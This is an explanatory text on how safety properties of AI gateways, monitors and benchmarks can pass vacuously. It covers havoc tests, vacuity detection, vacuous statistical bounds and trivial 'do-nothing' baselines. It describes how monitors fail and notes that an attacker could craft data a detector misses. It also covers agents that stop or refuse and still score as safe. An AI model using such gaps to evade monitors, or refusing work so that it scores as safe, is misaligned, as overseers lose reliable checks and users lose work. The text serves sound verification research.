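To havoc a component is to model it as able to return any value of its declared type. The havoc test uses this to find out which components a property depends on:

1. List the components and the type of value that each one returns.
2. Confirm that the property holds of the system as built.
3. Havoc one component, leave the others alone, and run the verifier again. Record whether the property still holds, and restore the component.
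4. Repeat this for every other component.
5. Havoc all the components at once and run the verifier a last time.

The property depends on the components whose havoc makes it fail. If it still holds even after step 5, the interface alone guarantees it, so it is tautological.

A system M satisfies a property P when B(M) ⊆ P. Let M′ be M with one component havocked. M′ can do everything that M can do, so B(M) ⊆ B(M′). If B(M′) ⊆ P, the property holds of M and of every system made by replacing that component. After step 5, M′ has every behaviour that the interface permits, so if the property still holds, P contains all of those behaviours.

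The scorer in the gateway example has three parts. A network produces a raw number, a clamp limits it to the range 0 to 1, and a threshold labels the request high risk if the score is above 0.8. The gateway blocks high-risk requests and allows the rest. Suppose the scorer labels some requests high risk, and the AI proposes to send something in some of those cases. Claim E, that every request is labelled low risk, is false of this system, so its row in the table describes a version whose faulty network always returns 0.1.

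| Claim | AI | Network | Clamp | Threshold | Gateway | All at once | What the claim is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the score lies between 0 and 1 | holds | holds | breaks | holds | holds | breaks | the clamp |
| B: every action is one of the four | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | nothing beyond the interface |
| C: a high-risk request is never allowed | holds | holds | holds | holds | breaks | breaks | the gateway |
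| D: a high-risk send is never allowed | holds | holds | holds | holds | breaks | breaks | the gateway |
| E: every request is labelled low risk | holds | breaks | breaks | breaks | holds | breaks | the scorer |

Claim A fails if, for example, the havocked clamp returns 7. The table assumes that the network returns a real number. If it can also return NaN, the entry under "Network" depends on how the clamp is implemented. The Python line above would still give a score in range, but NumPy's `clip` function would return NaN.

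Claim C still holds when the network is havocked, because the gateway blocks anything labelled "high risk", however the label was assigned. It would hold even if the scorer assigned labels at random, so the developer needs separate evidence that the scorer is accurate. Claim D has the same row as claim C, although it forbids less, because the test identifies which components a property depends on and does not measure how much the property rules out.

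Claim E is a substantial claim about the scorer, but it describes a defect, because a scorer that labels everything low risk is useless. A property can therefore pass the havoc test without being desirable.

The version with the faulty network also shows why step 5 is necessary. In that version, claim C still holds when any single component is havocked. A havocked gateway could allow high-risk requests, but there are none. Havocking the network could create some, but the intact gateway would block them. Claim C fails only when the gateway and a part of the scorer are havocked together, so someone who stopped after step 4 would wrongly conclude that it was tautological. This pattern may indicate a deliberate backup or, as here, a gateway that has never had anything to block.

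The test often takes little compute, because a verifier that treats a huge network as "any number" no longer has to analyse it. "Breaks" should mean that there is a counterexample, since a verifier that runs out of time has not found a violation. The declared type also has to include everything the component can return, including NaN and malformed text. Havoc can also be used to prove something about the software around an AI, as Moon and Varshney (2026) do in *Containment Verification*. They note that the list of available actions is a property of that software's interface, not of the AI.

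### Useless systems that pass

A quicker test is to look for a useless system that satisfies the property. Finding one shows that the property is insufficient on its own, but not that it is tautological, because the property may still rule out many other systems.

Classifier robustness is an extreme example. A classifier is globally robust if changing an input by less than some distance ε never changes its label. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* that when inputs are real numbers and every input is possible, only a constant classifier has this property. If a classifier gives two inputs different labels, the label must change somewhere on the line between them, and points on either side of that change can be arbitrarily close together. A classifier that labels everything "safe" is perfectly robust because its label never changes. Global robustness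 therefore does constrain classifiers, but so strongly that it rules out every one that anyone would want to use.

Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that attempts to certify robustness are futile, but this seems too strong for certificates about particular inputs. In their example, a classifier with one numerical input changes its label at about 0.6946. The input 0.7 therefore keeps its label under any change smaller than 0.0054, which may be useful to know.

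Agents that do nothing cause the same problem in safety benchmarks. In *SwarmSafe-Delta*, Zhu (2026) tested AI agents that receive a message from other agents before choosing an action, in situations where policy might require a step such as getting approval first. On tasks that the agent could complete safely without help, teams of four broke the policy in 21.4% of cases with the message and 1.0% without it. Withholding messages reduced violations, but it also made agents less successful when the action was harmless. On other tasks, where the message contained information that the agent needed, delivering it raised the rate of safe completion by 74.2 percentage points. Zhu therefore reports violations, safe completions and success on harmless tasks separately. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, notes that its label "SAFE" can mean either that the agent finished the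 work or that it stopped.

A benchmark's treatment of broken output can have a similar effect. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) counts a run with malformed tool calls as safe by construction, because the calls never reach the environment. That is reasonable for a single run, but an agent that produced only malformed calls would get a perfect safety score.

A program that ignores its input can also provide a baseline. R-Judge is a benchmark that asks models to identify the unsafe records among 571 records of agents at work. Its main metric, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged records that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe records that are flagged). If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, which gives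 0.690. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that five of 21 real models scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. The same program scores only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records.

*AgentTrust* (2026) describes a layer that screens agents' actions and gives it a "safety invariant", which is that it never hard-blocks a benign action. A layer that blocks nothing satisfies this invariant. It also seems doubtful that the invariant holds by construction, as the paper claims, because the layer blocks actions that its judge is confident are dangerous, and the judge can be wrong. If the judge could return any confidence score for any action, the layer would presumably block some harmless ones. The paper's replay of 45,000 actions is more persuasive, since it produced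 no hard block of a benign action. To judge the layer's value, a reader would also need to know how many dangerous actions it stopped.

### Statistical guarantees that exclude nothing

Statistical guarantees can be empty in the same way. An error rate is never above 1, so an upper bound of 1.07 holds for every classifier. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) calls such a bound vacuous. Vacuous bounds arise easily for large models because many methods add a penalty that grows with the number of adjustable weights.

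A bound below 1 excludes something, but perhaps not much. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports bounds of 0.856 at rank 4 and 1.071 at rank 64 for language models fine-tuned with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights whose size depends on the rank setting. The paper proposes to treat an adaptation as "certified safe" if its bound is below 1. This is a very weak test, because a model with an error rate of 0.856 would do far worse than a coin flip on a yes-or-no task. The bounds also concern only generalisation, meaning whether a model performs about as well on new data as on its training data. If the training data taught the model to be harmful, a tight bound would mean that the harm carries over to new data.

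Comparing a bound with random guessing is a more demanding test. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures prediction error in bits. A uniform guess among V possible tokens (words or pieces of words) has an error of log<sub>2</sub> V, which is about 18.0 bits for Gemma-2B. The proven bound is 13.60 bits with the larger of two calibration samples and 15.42 with the smaller. Both are below 18.0, so they rule out a model that guesses at random.

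Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, set a higher standard still, namely the accuracy of the model before fine-tuning. With probability at least 1 − δ, a fine-tuned model's true accuracy is no lower than its measured accuracy minus

(1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m],

where C is the size in bits of the change to the model, m is the number of training questions and n is the number of answers sampled for each. Take about 456,000 questions, as in their mathematics data, with n = 64 and δ = 0.05. For a change of 5,000 bits the penalty is about 0.07. For a change of ten million bits it is 3.1, and we learn only that even a model with a perfect measured score has an accuracy of at least −2.1.

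They therefore trained a model normally, transferred its skill to a copy with very few adjustable numbers, and rounded those numbers coarsely. The resulting bounds were 9–51% above the original model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the compressed model's own. Standard fine-tuning of the same model gave vacuous bounds. The guarantee applies only if the questions asked in use come from the same distribution as the training questions, so it doesn't cover an adversary who picks the questions.

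Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single one, and guarantees that the set contains the right label with a chosen probability. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) observes that at 100% the set has to contain every possible label, which makes it useless. For example, a risk scorer that always answered "low or high" would never be wrong. Lower levels have the same problem. A program that ignored its input and returned every label 90% of the time and no label otherwise would include the right label exactly 90% of the time.

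This also happens with large language models. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) applied a standard version of the method to next-token prediction, with a coverage target of 90%. The sets contained the right token 91.2% of the time but averaged 847 tokens. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) calls for predictions that are both reliable (the sets achieve the promised coverage) and informative (the sets are small enough to be useful). A developer should report how often the risk scorer returns a single label, with a separate figure for dangerous requests.

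### Bounding the risk of an agent's actions

Every probability is at most 1, so an upper bound of 1 on risk is empty too. *BEAVER* (2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a language model's response to a given prompt satisfies a constraint, and certifies the prompt as safe once the lower bound reaches a chosen threshold. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) computes a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response, also for one prompt at a time. A high bound proves that the model is dangerous on that prompt, but 0 is a correct lower bound for any model, so a low bound does not prove that it is safe. Work on agents is rarer, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found only one study of probabilistic safety among those it included.

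*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, for limiting the risk of an agent's actions. A monitor intercepts each action, computes an upper bound on the probability that it violates a policy, and blocks it if the bound is too high. In the paper's main example, an agent uses a tool to redact private data from a.txt, combines the result with b.txt, and emails the combined file to an outside company. a.txt is sensitive with probability 0.9 and b.txt with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The email leaks sensitive data if b.txt is sensitive, or if a.txt is sensitive and the tool fails.

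If these facts are independent, a leak from a.txt has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total risk is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. But we may not know whether they are independent. In the worst case, the tool fails only when a.txt is sensitive, so a leak from that file has probability 0.1, and the two kinds of leak never coincide, so the total risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would block the email if it used the worst-case figure, but allow it if it assumed independence. The difference can be much larger. If an agent redacts the same file twice, assuming independence gives a failure rate of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but if the tool misses the same data both times, the rate is still 0.1.

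Calculating the worst case exactly requires checking every combination of true and false facts, and each new fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster calculation that tracks only single facts and pairs, and they prove that its result is never below the exact worst case. If this bound is under the threshold, the true risk is too, provided the input probabilities are right.

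A monitor that returned 1 for every action would also satisfy that theorem, so the tests have to show that the bound is tight, and only some of the figures do. In the main comparison the monitor has a perfect "security" score, meaning it blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk called for blocking. The theorem guarantees this score, and a monitor that blocked everything would match it. The "utility" score is informative because it measures the share of blocked actions that warranted blocking, and the monitor scored between 0.983 and 1.000. On one set of command-line tasks, sampling under the assumption of independence caught only 60–70% of the actions it should have blocked. On both sets of agent tasks, the researchers generated the input probabilities at random and excluded the most complex cases, so the results are good evidence about the calculation but not about how often real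 agents leak data.

Long tasks can make the bound vacuous again. Suppose an agent merges 50 files, each with a 2% chance of being sensitive. The chance that at least one is sensitive is 64% if the files are independent, but 100% in the worst case, where no two are sensitive together. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can drift to 1.0 even when the initial probabilities are tiny. Knowing how the facts are related helps to prevent this.

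Unlike claim C, the risk bound depends on the accuracy of the components that judge the data. If we havocked the sensitivity detector and the redaction tool, any probability from 0 to 1 would be possible and the bound would be 1. The bound's value therefore comes from measurements. For the redaction tool, the method uses the number of failures in a series of trials to compute a Clopper–Pearson limit, a cautious upper estimate of the failure rate. At 95% confidence, the limit is 3% with no failures in 100 trials, 26% with no failures in 10 trials, and 100% with no trials at all.

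The trials have to use data similar to what the agent will meet. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume, but do not test, that attackers cannot influence how often the tools fail. An attacker who wrote a secret in a form the detector tends to miss could push the true risk above the bound.

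## Checking for vacuous passes in model checking

The havoc test replaces parts of a system to find out which of them a property depends on. Vacuity detection instead replaces parts of the property. If a developer can swap some part of a claim for anything and the model checker still returns "true", that part did not affect the result, and the claim may have passed for a reason nobody intended. The check is automatic and takes a few more runs of the model checker. It is good at finding rules that hold because their condition never arises, but it misses some claims that are empty in other ways, including claim A.

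### From antecedent failure to vacuity

In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) trace the idea of vacuity to Beatty and Bryant, who in 1994 described antecedent failure in claims of the form "always, if p then q". The usual example is "an acknowledgement eventually follows every request", which is true of any model whose environment never sends a request.

Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, at IBM's Haifa research laboratory, extended the idea to other kinds of formula in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997). They reported that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. For formulas that passed non-vacuously, their tool produced an example run, and examining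 it revealed a problem in about 10% of cases. If 100 formulas all passed on a first run, these rates would mean 20 vacuous passes and another 8 problems among the remaining 80.

The figures show that professional specification writers regularly made vacuous claims and had not noticed this by reading the formulas. They summarise one laboratory's experience with circuits in the 1990s, so they don't measure how often claims about AI systems are vacuous.

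Beer and colleagues used two definitions, which later work has kept or adapted. A part ψ of a formula φ *affects* φ in a model M if replacing ψ with some other formula would change the result of checking φ in M. The formula φ is *vacuous* in M if at least one of its parts does not affect it in M. In the request example, "an acknowledgement eventually follows" does not affect the formula, because the claim would still pass if we replaced that part with any other formula, even one that is always false.

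### Why one replacement is enough

Applying the definition directly would require infinitely many checks, one for each formula that could replace ψ. Using the polarity of ψ reduces these to a single check. An occurrence of ψ is positive if it lies under an even number of negations, and negative otherwise. "A → B" (if A then B) is short for "not A, or B", so A lies under one more negation than B. In "always (high → blocked)", `blocked` is therefore positive and `high` is negative.

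If we replace a positive part of a formula with something that is true whenever the old part was, and perhaps at other times too, every run that satisfied the formula still satisfies it. This is because making the inputs of "and", "or", "always", "eventually", "next" or "until" true more often never makes the result false where it was true before. "Not" reverses the effect, and an even number of reversals cancel out.

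Let φ hold in M, and let ψ be a single positive occurrence of a subformula in φ. The main result is that ψ does not affect φ in M exactly when φ still holds in M with ψ replaced by *false*.

To prove it, let P<sub>ξ</sub> be the set of runs that satisfy φ when ξ replaces ψ. If ψ does not affect φ, then no replacement changes the result, including replacement with *false*. For the other direction, suppose that φ holds with *false*, so that B(M) ⊆ P<sub>false</sub>. Since *false* implies every formula ξ, the previous paragraph gives P<sub>false</sub> ⊆ P<sub>ξ</sub>. Therefore B(M) ⊆ P<sub>ξ</sub> for every ξ, and no replacement can make the formula fail. For a negative occurrence, the same argument works with *true*.

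In other words, we give ψ the value that makes the claim hardest to satisfy. If the claim survives that, it survives everything.

A tool needs to test only the smallest parts of a formula, the occurrences of basic statements such as `high`. If a larger part doesn't affect the formula, nothing inside it does either, because a change inside the larger part just turns that part into a different formula. A claim with n such occurrences therefore needs at most n extra runs of the model checker. No strengthened formula is longer than the original, so in the worst case each extra run takes about as much computation as the first. It often takes less in practice, because a claim that isn't vacuous fails when strengthened, and the tool can stop at the first counterexample.

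Beer and colleagues at IBM worked with a restricted class of formulas and skipped parts of a formula that they thought would not produce interesting results. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* (2003), extended the method to CTL*, a logic that includes most of the temporal formulas engineers write, and tested every part of a formula. The difference in which parts were tested probably explains why the IBM team found that vacuous passes always indicated a real problem, while users of later tools complained of false alarms.

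### The gateway's claims

The gateway blocks requests that the scorer labels high risk and allows the rest. Suppose that the AI proposes each of its four actions from time to time, and that both the sends and the other actions get a mixture of labels. Claim C is

always (high → blocked),

and claim D is

always ((high and send) → blocked).

Claim E is false of this system, so it doesn't need a vacuity check. For the other two claims, we replace each basic statement in turn and test whether the resulting stronger claim holds.

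| Claim | Replacement | Stronger claim | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | `blocked` by false | the scorer never labels a request high risk | no |
| C | `high` by true | the gateway blocks every request | no |
| D | `blocked` by false | the AI never makes a high-risk send | no |
| D | `high` by true | the gateway blocks every send | no |
| D | `send` by true | the gateway blocks every high-risk request | yes |

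Claim C is not vacuous, because it rules out 4 of the 16 combinations of action, label and outcome. Each of its two stronger versions rules out 4 more. A system's pass on claim C is non-vacuous if the system can produce at least one high-risk request that the gateway blocks and at least one low-risk request that the gateway allows.

With the faulty network that always returns 0.1, the scorer never labels a request high risk, so claim C still holds when `blocked` is replaced by false. The check therefore shows that the gateway's decision does not affect the claim. The havoc test revealed this fault only when we replaced two components together, but the vacuity check finds it in one run. If the scorer instead labelled every request high risk, the gateway would block them all, and replacing `high` by true would reveal the fault.

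Claim D is vacuous, although nothing is wrong with the system. The word `send` makes no difference because the gateway blocks every high-risk request, whatever the action. The stronger claim in the last row is claim C, so the warning shows that a better claim is available for the same effort. It also separates C from D, which had identical rows in the havoc table. Claim D is still useful because it rules out a high-risk send getting through.

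### Interesting witnesses

When a stronger claim fails, the model checker returns a counterexample to it. This run satisfies the original claim and shows that the replaced part makes a difference. Beer and colleagues, whose tool produced the 10% figure, call a run that satisfies a formula non-vacuously an interesting witness. Engineers can inspect a witness when a claim passes, just as they can inspect a counterexample when it fails.

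For claim C, the counterexample to "the scorer never labels a request high risk" might be combination 12, in which the AI proposes a send, the scorer labels it high risk, and the gateway blocks it. The counterexample to "the gateway blocks every request" might be combination 1, an allowed low-risk read. If the model handles a series of requests, a single run can contain both combinations.

Reading a witness can reveal problems that the claim doesn't cover. For example, the run might show that the high label was a default value the scorer returns while loading. Claim C is true and non-vacuous, but the engineer now has reason to check whether a loaded scorer ever labels anything high risk.

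A witness proves only that a case can occur in the model. Claim C is non-vacuous even if the scorer labels only one dangerous request in a billion as high risk, or gives that label only to questions about the weather. The model checker returns whichever run it finds, often one of the shortest, and that run may not be typical. So the 10% of formulas in which IBM's engineers discovered a problem are those where someone happened to notice something odd in a single example.

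### Empty claims that pass the check

Take the statement "every request is either high risk or not high risk", or

always (high or not high).

The property "every request is high risk or not high risk" is true of every system, yet the check reports that both occurrences of `high` matter. Replacing the positive occurrence by false gives "no request is high risk", which fails. Replacing the negative occurrence by true gives "every request is high risk", which also fails. The check goes wrong because it replaces one occurrence at a time, which gives `high` two different meanings in the same property.

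Claim A also passes as non-vacuous. It says

always (score ≥ 0 and score ≤ 1).

If we replace "score ≥ 0" with false, the claim becomes "always false", which no run satisfies. The same happens if we replace "score ≤ 1". Both parts affect the result, so the check gives no warning. A developer could truthfully report that claim A was proved and passed a vacuity check, even though the clamp alone makes the claim true.

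Claim B lists the four actions: always (read or write or send or stop). If we replace `read` with false, the claim becomes that every action is a write, a send or a stop, which fails as soon as the AI reads something. Since the AI proposes each action at some point, every part of the claim affects the result. If the AI never wrote anything, the check would give a warning about `write`. The warning would disappear once the model allowed the AI to write, but claim B would still rule nothing out.

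### Replacing all occurrences together

Armoni and colleagues, in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* (2003), proposed a definition called trace vacuity that deals with "high or not high". They replace every occurrence of a part of the formula with the same new signal x, which may be true or false at each moment regardless of what the system does. The formula is vacuous in that part if it holds for every sequence of values of x.

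For formulas about single runs, the check is ordinary model checking with one extra input. The tool adds x to the model as a signal that can take either value at every step, replaces the chosen part of the formula with x, and checks the model again. The example becomes "always (x or not x)", which holds whatever x does, so the check now reports that the claim is vacuous in `high`. Armoni and colleagues showed that this check is in the same complexity class as model checking.

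Trace vacuity makes no difference to claim A. "Score ≥ 0" and "score ≤ 1" are different statements that each occur once, so replacing all occurrences together is the same as replacing them one at a time. If we replaced the score itself with an arbitrary number, the claim would fail for 7, which shows that it does exclude something. But the clamp prevents a score of 7, and the AI has nothing to do with it. A developer can't discover this by changing the wording of the claim and has to change the system instead, as the havoc test does.

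Whether trace vacuity detects the problem with claim B depends on how the claim is written. Suppose the tool stores an action as two bits, with 00 for read, 01 for write, 10 for send and 11 for stop. Claim B then lists all four combinations of bits, which makes it a tautology. It remains one if we replace the first bit by x throughout, so the check detects the problem. If the tool instead treats "the action is read", "the action is write" and so on as four unrelated statements, replacing any of them by x makes the claim fail, and the check finds nothing. Gurfinkel and Chechik prove that a formula that is true in every model is vacuous under the robust definition they propose, provided it contains at least one basic statement. Their theorem covers only formulas that are true by logic alone, so it doesn't apply to the second version of claim B, whose truth also depends on the system's types.

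Armoni and colleagues had another reason for introducing x. Under the original definition, people can remove a vacuity warning by adding irrelevant signals to the model, which leaves the definition not much use. This happens because the definition considers replacements by formulas, and the available formulas depend on the model's signals. Suppose a model has a single state that repeats forever, and the claim is "in every state, the next value of p is already settled", meaning that p is true in all the next states or false in all of them. Every formula has the same value at every moment in this model, so the claim holds whatever formula replaces p, and it counts as vacuous. Now suppose the model gains an unrelated component that flips a coin to set a signal q at each step. Replacing p by q makes the claim fail, because the next value of q is not settled. The claim therefore no longer counts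 as vacuous, although the new component has no connection with p.

### Branching time

The claims so far concern single runs. Branching-time logics can also express which alternatives are open at a given moment, as in "From every state, there is some continuation in which the operator stops the agent." This claim may be true even if the operator never stops the agent in most runs, and it cannot be expressed as a set of permitted runs.

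Gurfinkel and Chechik show that trace vacuity is unreliable for such formulas. The earlier claim that the next value of p is already settled is an example. In the model with one repeating state, each moment has a single successor, so the next value of x is settled whatever values x takes, and the claim is vacuous in p. But an engineer could draw the same system with two identical states, each of which can lead to either. Now x may be true in one state and false in the other, so the claim fails for x. Only the first model therefore produces a vacuity warning, even though no temporal formula can distinguish the two.

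Bisimulation vacuity considers every model that behaves the same way as the given one. A formula counts as vacuous in a part only if it holds in all of those models, whatever proposition replaces that part. The vacuity result therefore can't depend on how someone drew the diagram or on whether the model contains unrelated components.

Under the new definition, vacuity is much harder to check in general. For CTL, a common branching-time logic, the worst-case time grows exponentially, and for the larger CTL* it is doubly exponential. But Gurfinkel and Chechik identify large classes of formulas for which the check is no harder than model checking. One class consists of true formulas that quantify only over all continuations, never over some continuation. Another consists of formulas in which all occurrences of the tested part have the same polarity. For these, the old and new definitions agree,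 and simply replacing the part with true or false gives the right answer. Claims C and D belong to this group, so a developer can check them without the more elaborate theory.

### Vacuity without a model

Some specifications are faulty whatever system they describe, and an engineer can find the fault before there is anything to verify. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, call a formula inherently vacuous if it is equivalent to the formula that results from replacing some part by an arbitrary x. Their example is

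always (busy → eventually grant) and always (not busy → eventually grant).

Replacing every `busy` with x does not change the formula's meaning. Both versions are equivalent to "always eventually grant", whether or not `busy` holds.

Another definition would count a formula as inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. Fisman and colleagues prove that the two definitions are equivalent, even though this one allows the irrelevant part to differ between systems. Suppose that each part of a formula matters in at least one system that satisfies the formula. We can take one such system for each part and combine them into a single system that runs as one of them, chosen at the start. Each of its runs is a run of one of the original systems, so it satisfies the formula. Every part matters in the combined system, so it satisfies the formula non-vacuously. Therefore, if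 all systems that satisfy a formula do so vacuously, at least one part must be irrelevant in all of them.

The proof requires systems with more than one possible run. Although "p or q" is a good specification, a system with a single run satisfies it by making p, q, or both true at the start, and in each case at least one of the two is unnecessary.

Checking for inherent vacuity is in the same complexity class as checking whether any system could satisfy the formula, and both need memory polynomial in the formula's length. The check is harder for open systems, which have inputs they do not control. The gateway is an open system because it does not control what the AI proposes. For such systems, Fisman and colleagues compare formulas by which systems can guarantee them against every possible input, and the worst-case time becomes doubly exponential. Checking whether any open system could meet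 the specification has the same worst-case complexity.

In one of their examples, a beginner might write "always (error → (error until error))" to mean "if an error signal appears, it stays on forever". But `error until error` only requires `error` to hold until a moment when `error` holds, and if there is an error now, that moment has already come. The formula is a tautology, so an error signal that flickers on and off satisfies it. A correct version is "always (error → always error)".

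Redundancy is another form of inherent vacuity. Fisman and colleagues cite an experiment on a real hardware block specified with 50 formulas. In one set of 17, 9 were redundant because they followed from other formulas in the set. Listing both claim C and claim D would create the same problem, because D follows from C. A long list of verified properties can contain much less information than its length suggests, so a reader should check which properties would remain after removing those implied by the rest.

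An inherently vacuous specification may still be worth keeping unchanged. Different people often write the rules for different modes of a system, and these rules may happen to agree for now. If the designers expect to refine the modes separately, merging the rules would make later work harder. It still helps them to know that the mode currently makes no difference.

### Physical signals and test runs

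Cars, medical devices and robots produce measurements that vary continuously, and their specifications often contain deadlines. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people with a working knowledge of temporal logic to translate requirements from English. One requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds, a vehicle's speed would go over 100 and stay above 100 for 20 seconds. A participant with a background in formal logic answered

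within 30 seconds, at some moment: (speed > 100 → speed > 100 for the next 20 seconds).

The formula is true of every vehicle. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, as it is for a parked car, the "if" part is false at that moment and the implication is true. Otherwise the speed is above 100 for all 30 seconds, which include the 20 seconds that the "then" part requires. The participant should have written "and" instead of the arrow. An implication usually belongs after "always", because after "at some moment" a single moment when its condition is false satisfies it.

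This example also shows why the choice of definition matters. Suppose a model of the vehicle includes one run in which it stays parked and one in which it drives at 120 throughout. The parked run violates the formula if we replace the first "speed > 100" with true, and the fast run violates it if we replace the second with false. Checking occurrences one at a time would therefore give no warning, while replacing both with x would reveal the tautology.

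Dokhanchi and colleagues run three checks before testing the system. Their tool looks first for formulas that are tautologies or can't be satisfied, then for redundant parts, and finally for parts that make no difference. To do this properly, it must account for how the measurements are related. For example, a requirement might say that within 10 seconds, either the speed exceeds 100 or, within a further 10 seconds, it exceeds 80. The first alternative is superfluous, since any speed above 100 is also above 80. A tool that treats "speed > 100" and "speed > 80" as unrelated statements cannot detect this. Dokhanchi and colleagues' tool therefore divides the range into pieces that don't overlap. It introduces a statement c for speeds above 80 and up to 100, and rewrites "speed > 80" as "speed > 100 or c". The vacuity check then finds the superfluous part. With many measurements, the number of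 pieces can grow exponentially, though the formulas people write tend to be small.

We can apply the same method to claim A. Its two statements divide the possible scores into those below 0, those from 0 to 1, and those above 1, and the claim becomes "the score is always in the middle piece". This is not yet a tautology, because a score of 7 is arithmetically possible. If we also add the score's declared range of 0 to 1 to the tool's input, the outer pieces are empty and the claim reduces to "true". So the tool can show that claim A is trivial, but only if someone supplies the declared range.

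Many sound specifications become vacuous only in particular tests. For example, a specification may require that any request in the first 5 seconds receive an acknowledgement within 10 seconds. A test with no request in those 5 seconds satisfies this requirement without checking any acknowledgement, so a developer should not count it as a success. Dokhanchi and colleagues call the signal recorded in such a test vacuous.

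To detect vacuous signals automatically, the method works out the period in which each condition could have mattered. Suppose a rule applies from second 1 to second 2 and contains another rule, "if c, then d follows", which applies from 4 to 6 seconds after that. Adding the two intervals shows that c matters only from second 5 to second 8. If c happens only at second 20, someone who simply searched the log for c would find it and conclude that the test had exercised the rule. But the test was still vacuous, because the inner rule does not apply at second 20.

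This kind of check needs only a log, so it suits systems whose AI component is too large to model. If a developer reports that claim C held for ten million requests, a reader should ask how many of them the scorer labelled high risk. If it labelled none, the gateway never had to block anything. If it labelled 40,000, the gateway blocked all of them, which is evidence about the gateway but not about the scorer.

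A single test seldom exercises every part of a specification, so a vacuity check on one log can mislead, for the same reason that "p or q" looks vacuous in a system with one run. It makes more sense to check whether each part mattered in at least one of the tests.

### Too many warnings

Vacuity checkers can produce more warnings than users want to read. In *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, Ben-David and Kupferman discuss a traffic light with the specification "always (car → eventually green)". Many traffic lights turn green periodically, whether or not a car is waiting. Such a light also satisfies "always eventually green", so `car` makes no difference and the checker issues a warning. The designer, who took the formula from a standard set meant for all kinds of traffic lights, regards the warning as a false alarm. Designers who see many false alarms start to ignore real problems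 too. According to Ben-David and Kupferman, some tools now report only certain kinds of vacuity so that users don't lose patience.

One earlier proposal limited warnings to formulas that the environment alone guaranteed, and another limited them to antecedent failures. Ben-David and Kupferman would keep all the warnings but rank them. They imagine a random run in which each basic statement independently has probability ½ of being true at each moment. For each warning, they calculate the probability that such a run would satisfy the stronger formula. Warnings with a low probability rank near the top, because the system satisfies something very unlikely to be true by chance.

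The property "always (request → eventually ready)" can produce two warnings. The first, "there is never a request", has probability 0 because a random run will contain a request sooner or later. The second, "ready keeps recurring", has probability 1. The ranking correctly places the first above the second, because a system with no requests has probably lost them through a modelling error, while a system in which ready keeps recurring may just be working well.

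Calculating the exact probability is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. Ben-David and Kupferman therefore offer a quick estimate that works through the formula from the inside out and treats its parts as independent. It gives "p or not p" a probability of ¾ and "always (p or not p)" a probability of 0, though both should be 1. They welcome this error because it moves oddly constructed formulas up the list, where someone will look at them.

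In a random run, any formula that begins with "always" has probability either 0 or 1, which would leave many warnings tied. To avoid this, Ben-David and Kupferman suggest removing the "always" and comparing the probabilities of what is inside, and also measuring how far the probability drops from the original formula to the stronger one. In the request example, the part of the original formula inside the "always" has probability 1. The probability falls to ½ for "no request now" and stays at 1 for "eventually ready".

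Their evidence is a set of worked examples where the ranking agrees with their own sense of what is interesting. They did not test the ranking on designers, and it works less well on the gateway. If `high`, `send` and `blocked` are each true half the time, the inside of claim D has probability ⅞ and all three stronger versions have probability ¾. The ranking therefore treats "the AI never makes a high-risk send", which would be a reason to worry that claim D had never been tested, the same as "the gateway blocks every high-risk request", which would be good news. If we assume instead that all 16 combinations are equally likely, a send has probability ¼. The probability of the worrying version then rises to ⅞ while the other stays at ¾, so the ranking places the good news above the reason to worry.

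The ranking works for the request example because the two warnings differ in how they involve time. One is that something never happens, and the other is that something keeps happening. Claims C and D concern one request at a time, so their warnings don't differ in this way. For a handful of claims like these, a developer can skip the ranking and translate each warning into the stronger claim that the system satisfies. For example, "The scorer never labels a request high risk" would alarm anyone who knows what the scorer is for.

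## Detecting contradictory assumptions in program proofs

Vacuity checks examine the claim, but in a program proof the problem may be in the assumptions. Verifiers don't normally warn about contradictory assumptions, because each proof that rests on them is logically valid. An engineer can detect a contradiction by using the verifier to try to prove something false, or by examining which facts a proof used.

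### How a contradiction proves everything

Suppose an engineer wants to prove facts about the gateway without analysing the scorer's neural network. No score in the test data exceeded 0.5, so the engineer adds the assumption that scores never exceed 0.5. Later, a colleague wants to know what happens to dangerous requests and starts a proof by supposing that a request scores above 0.8.

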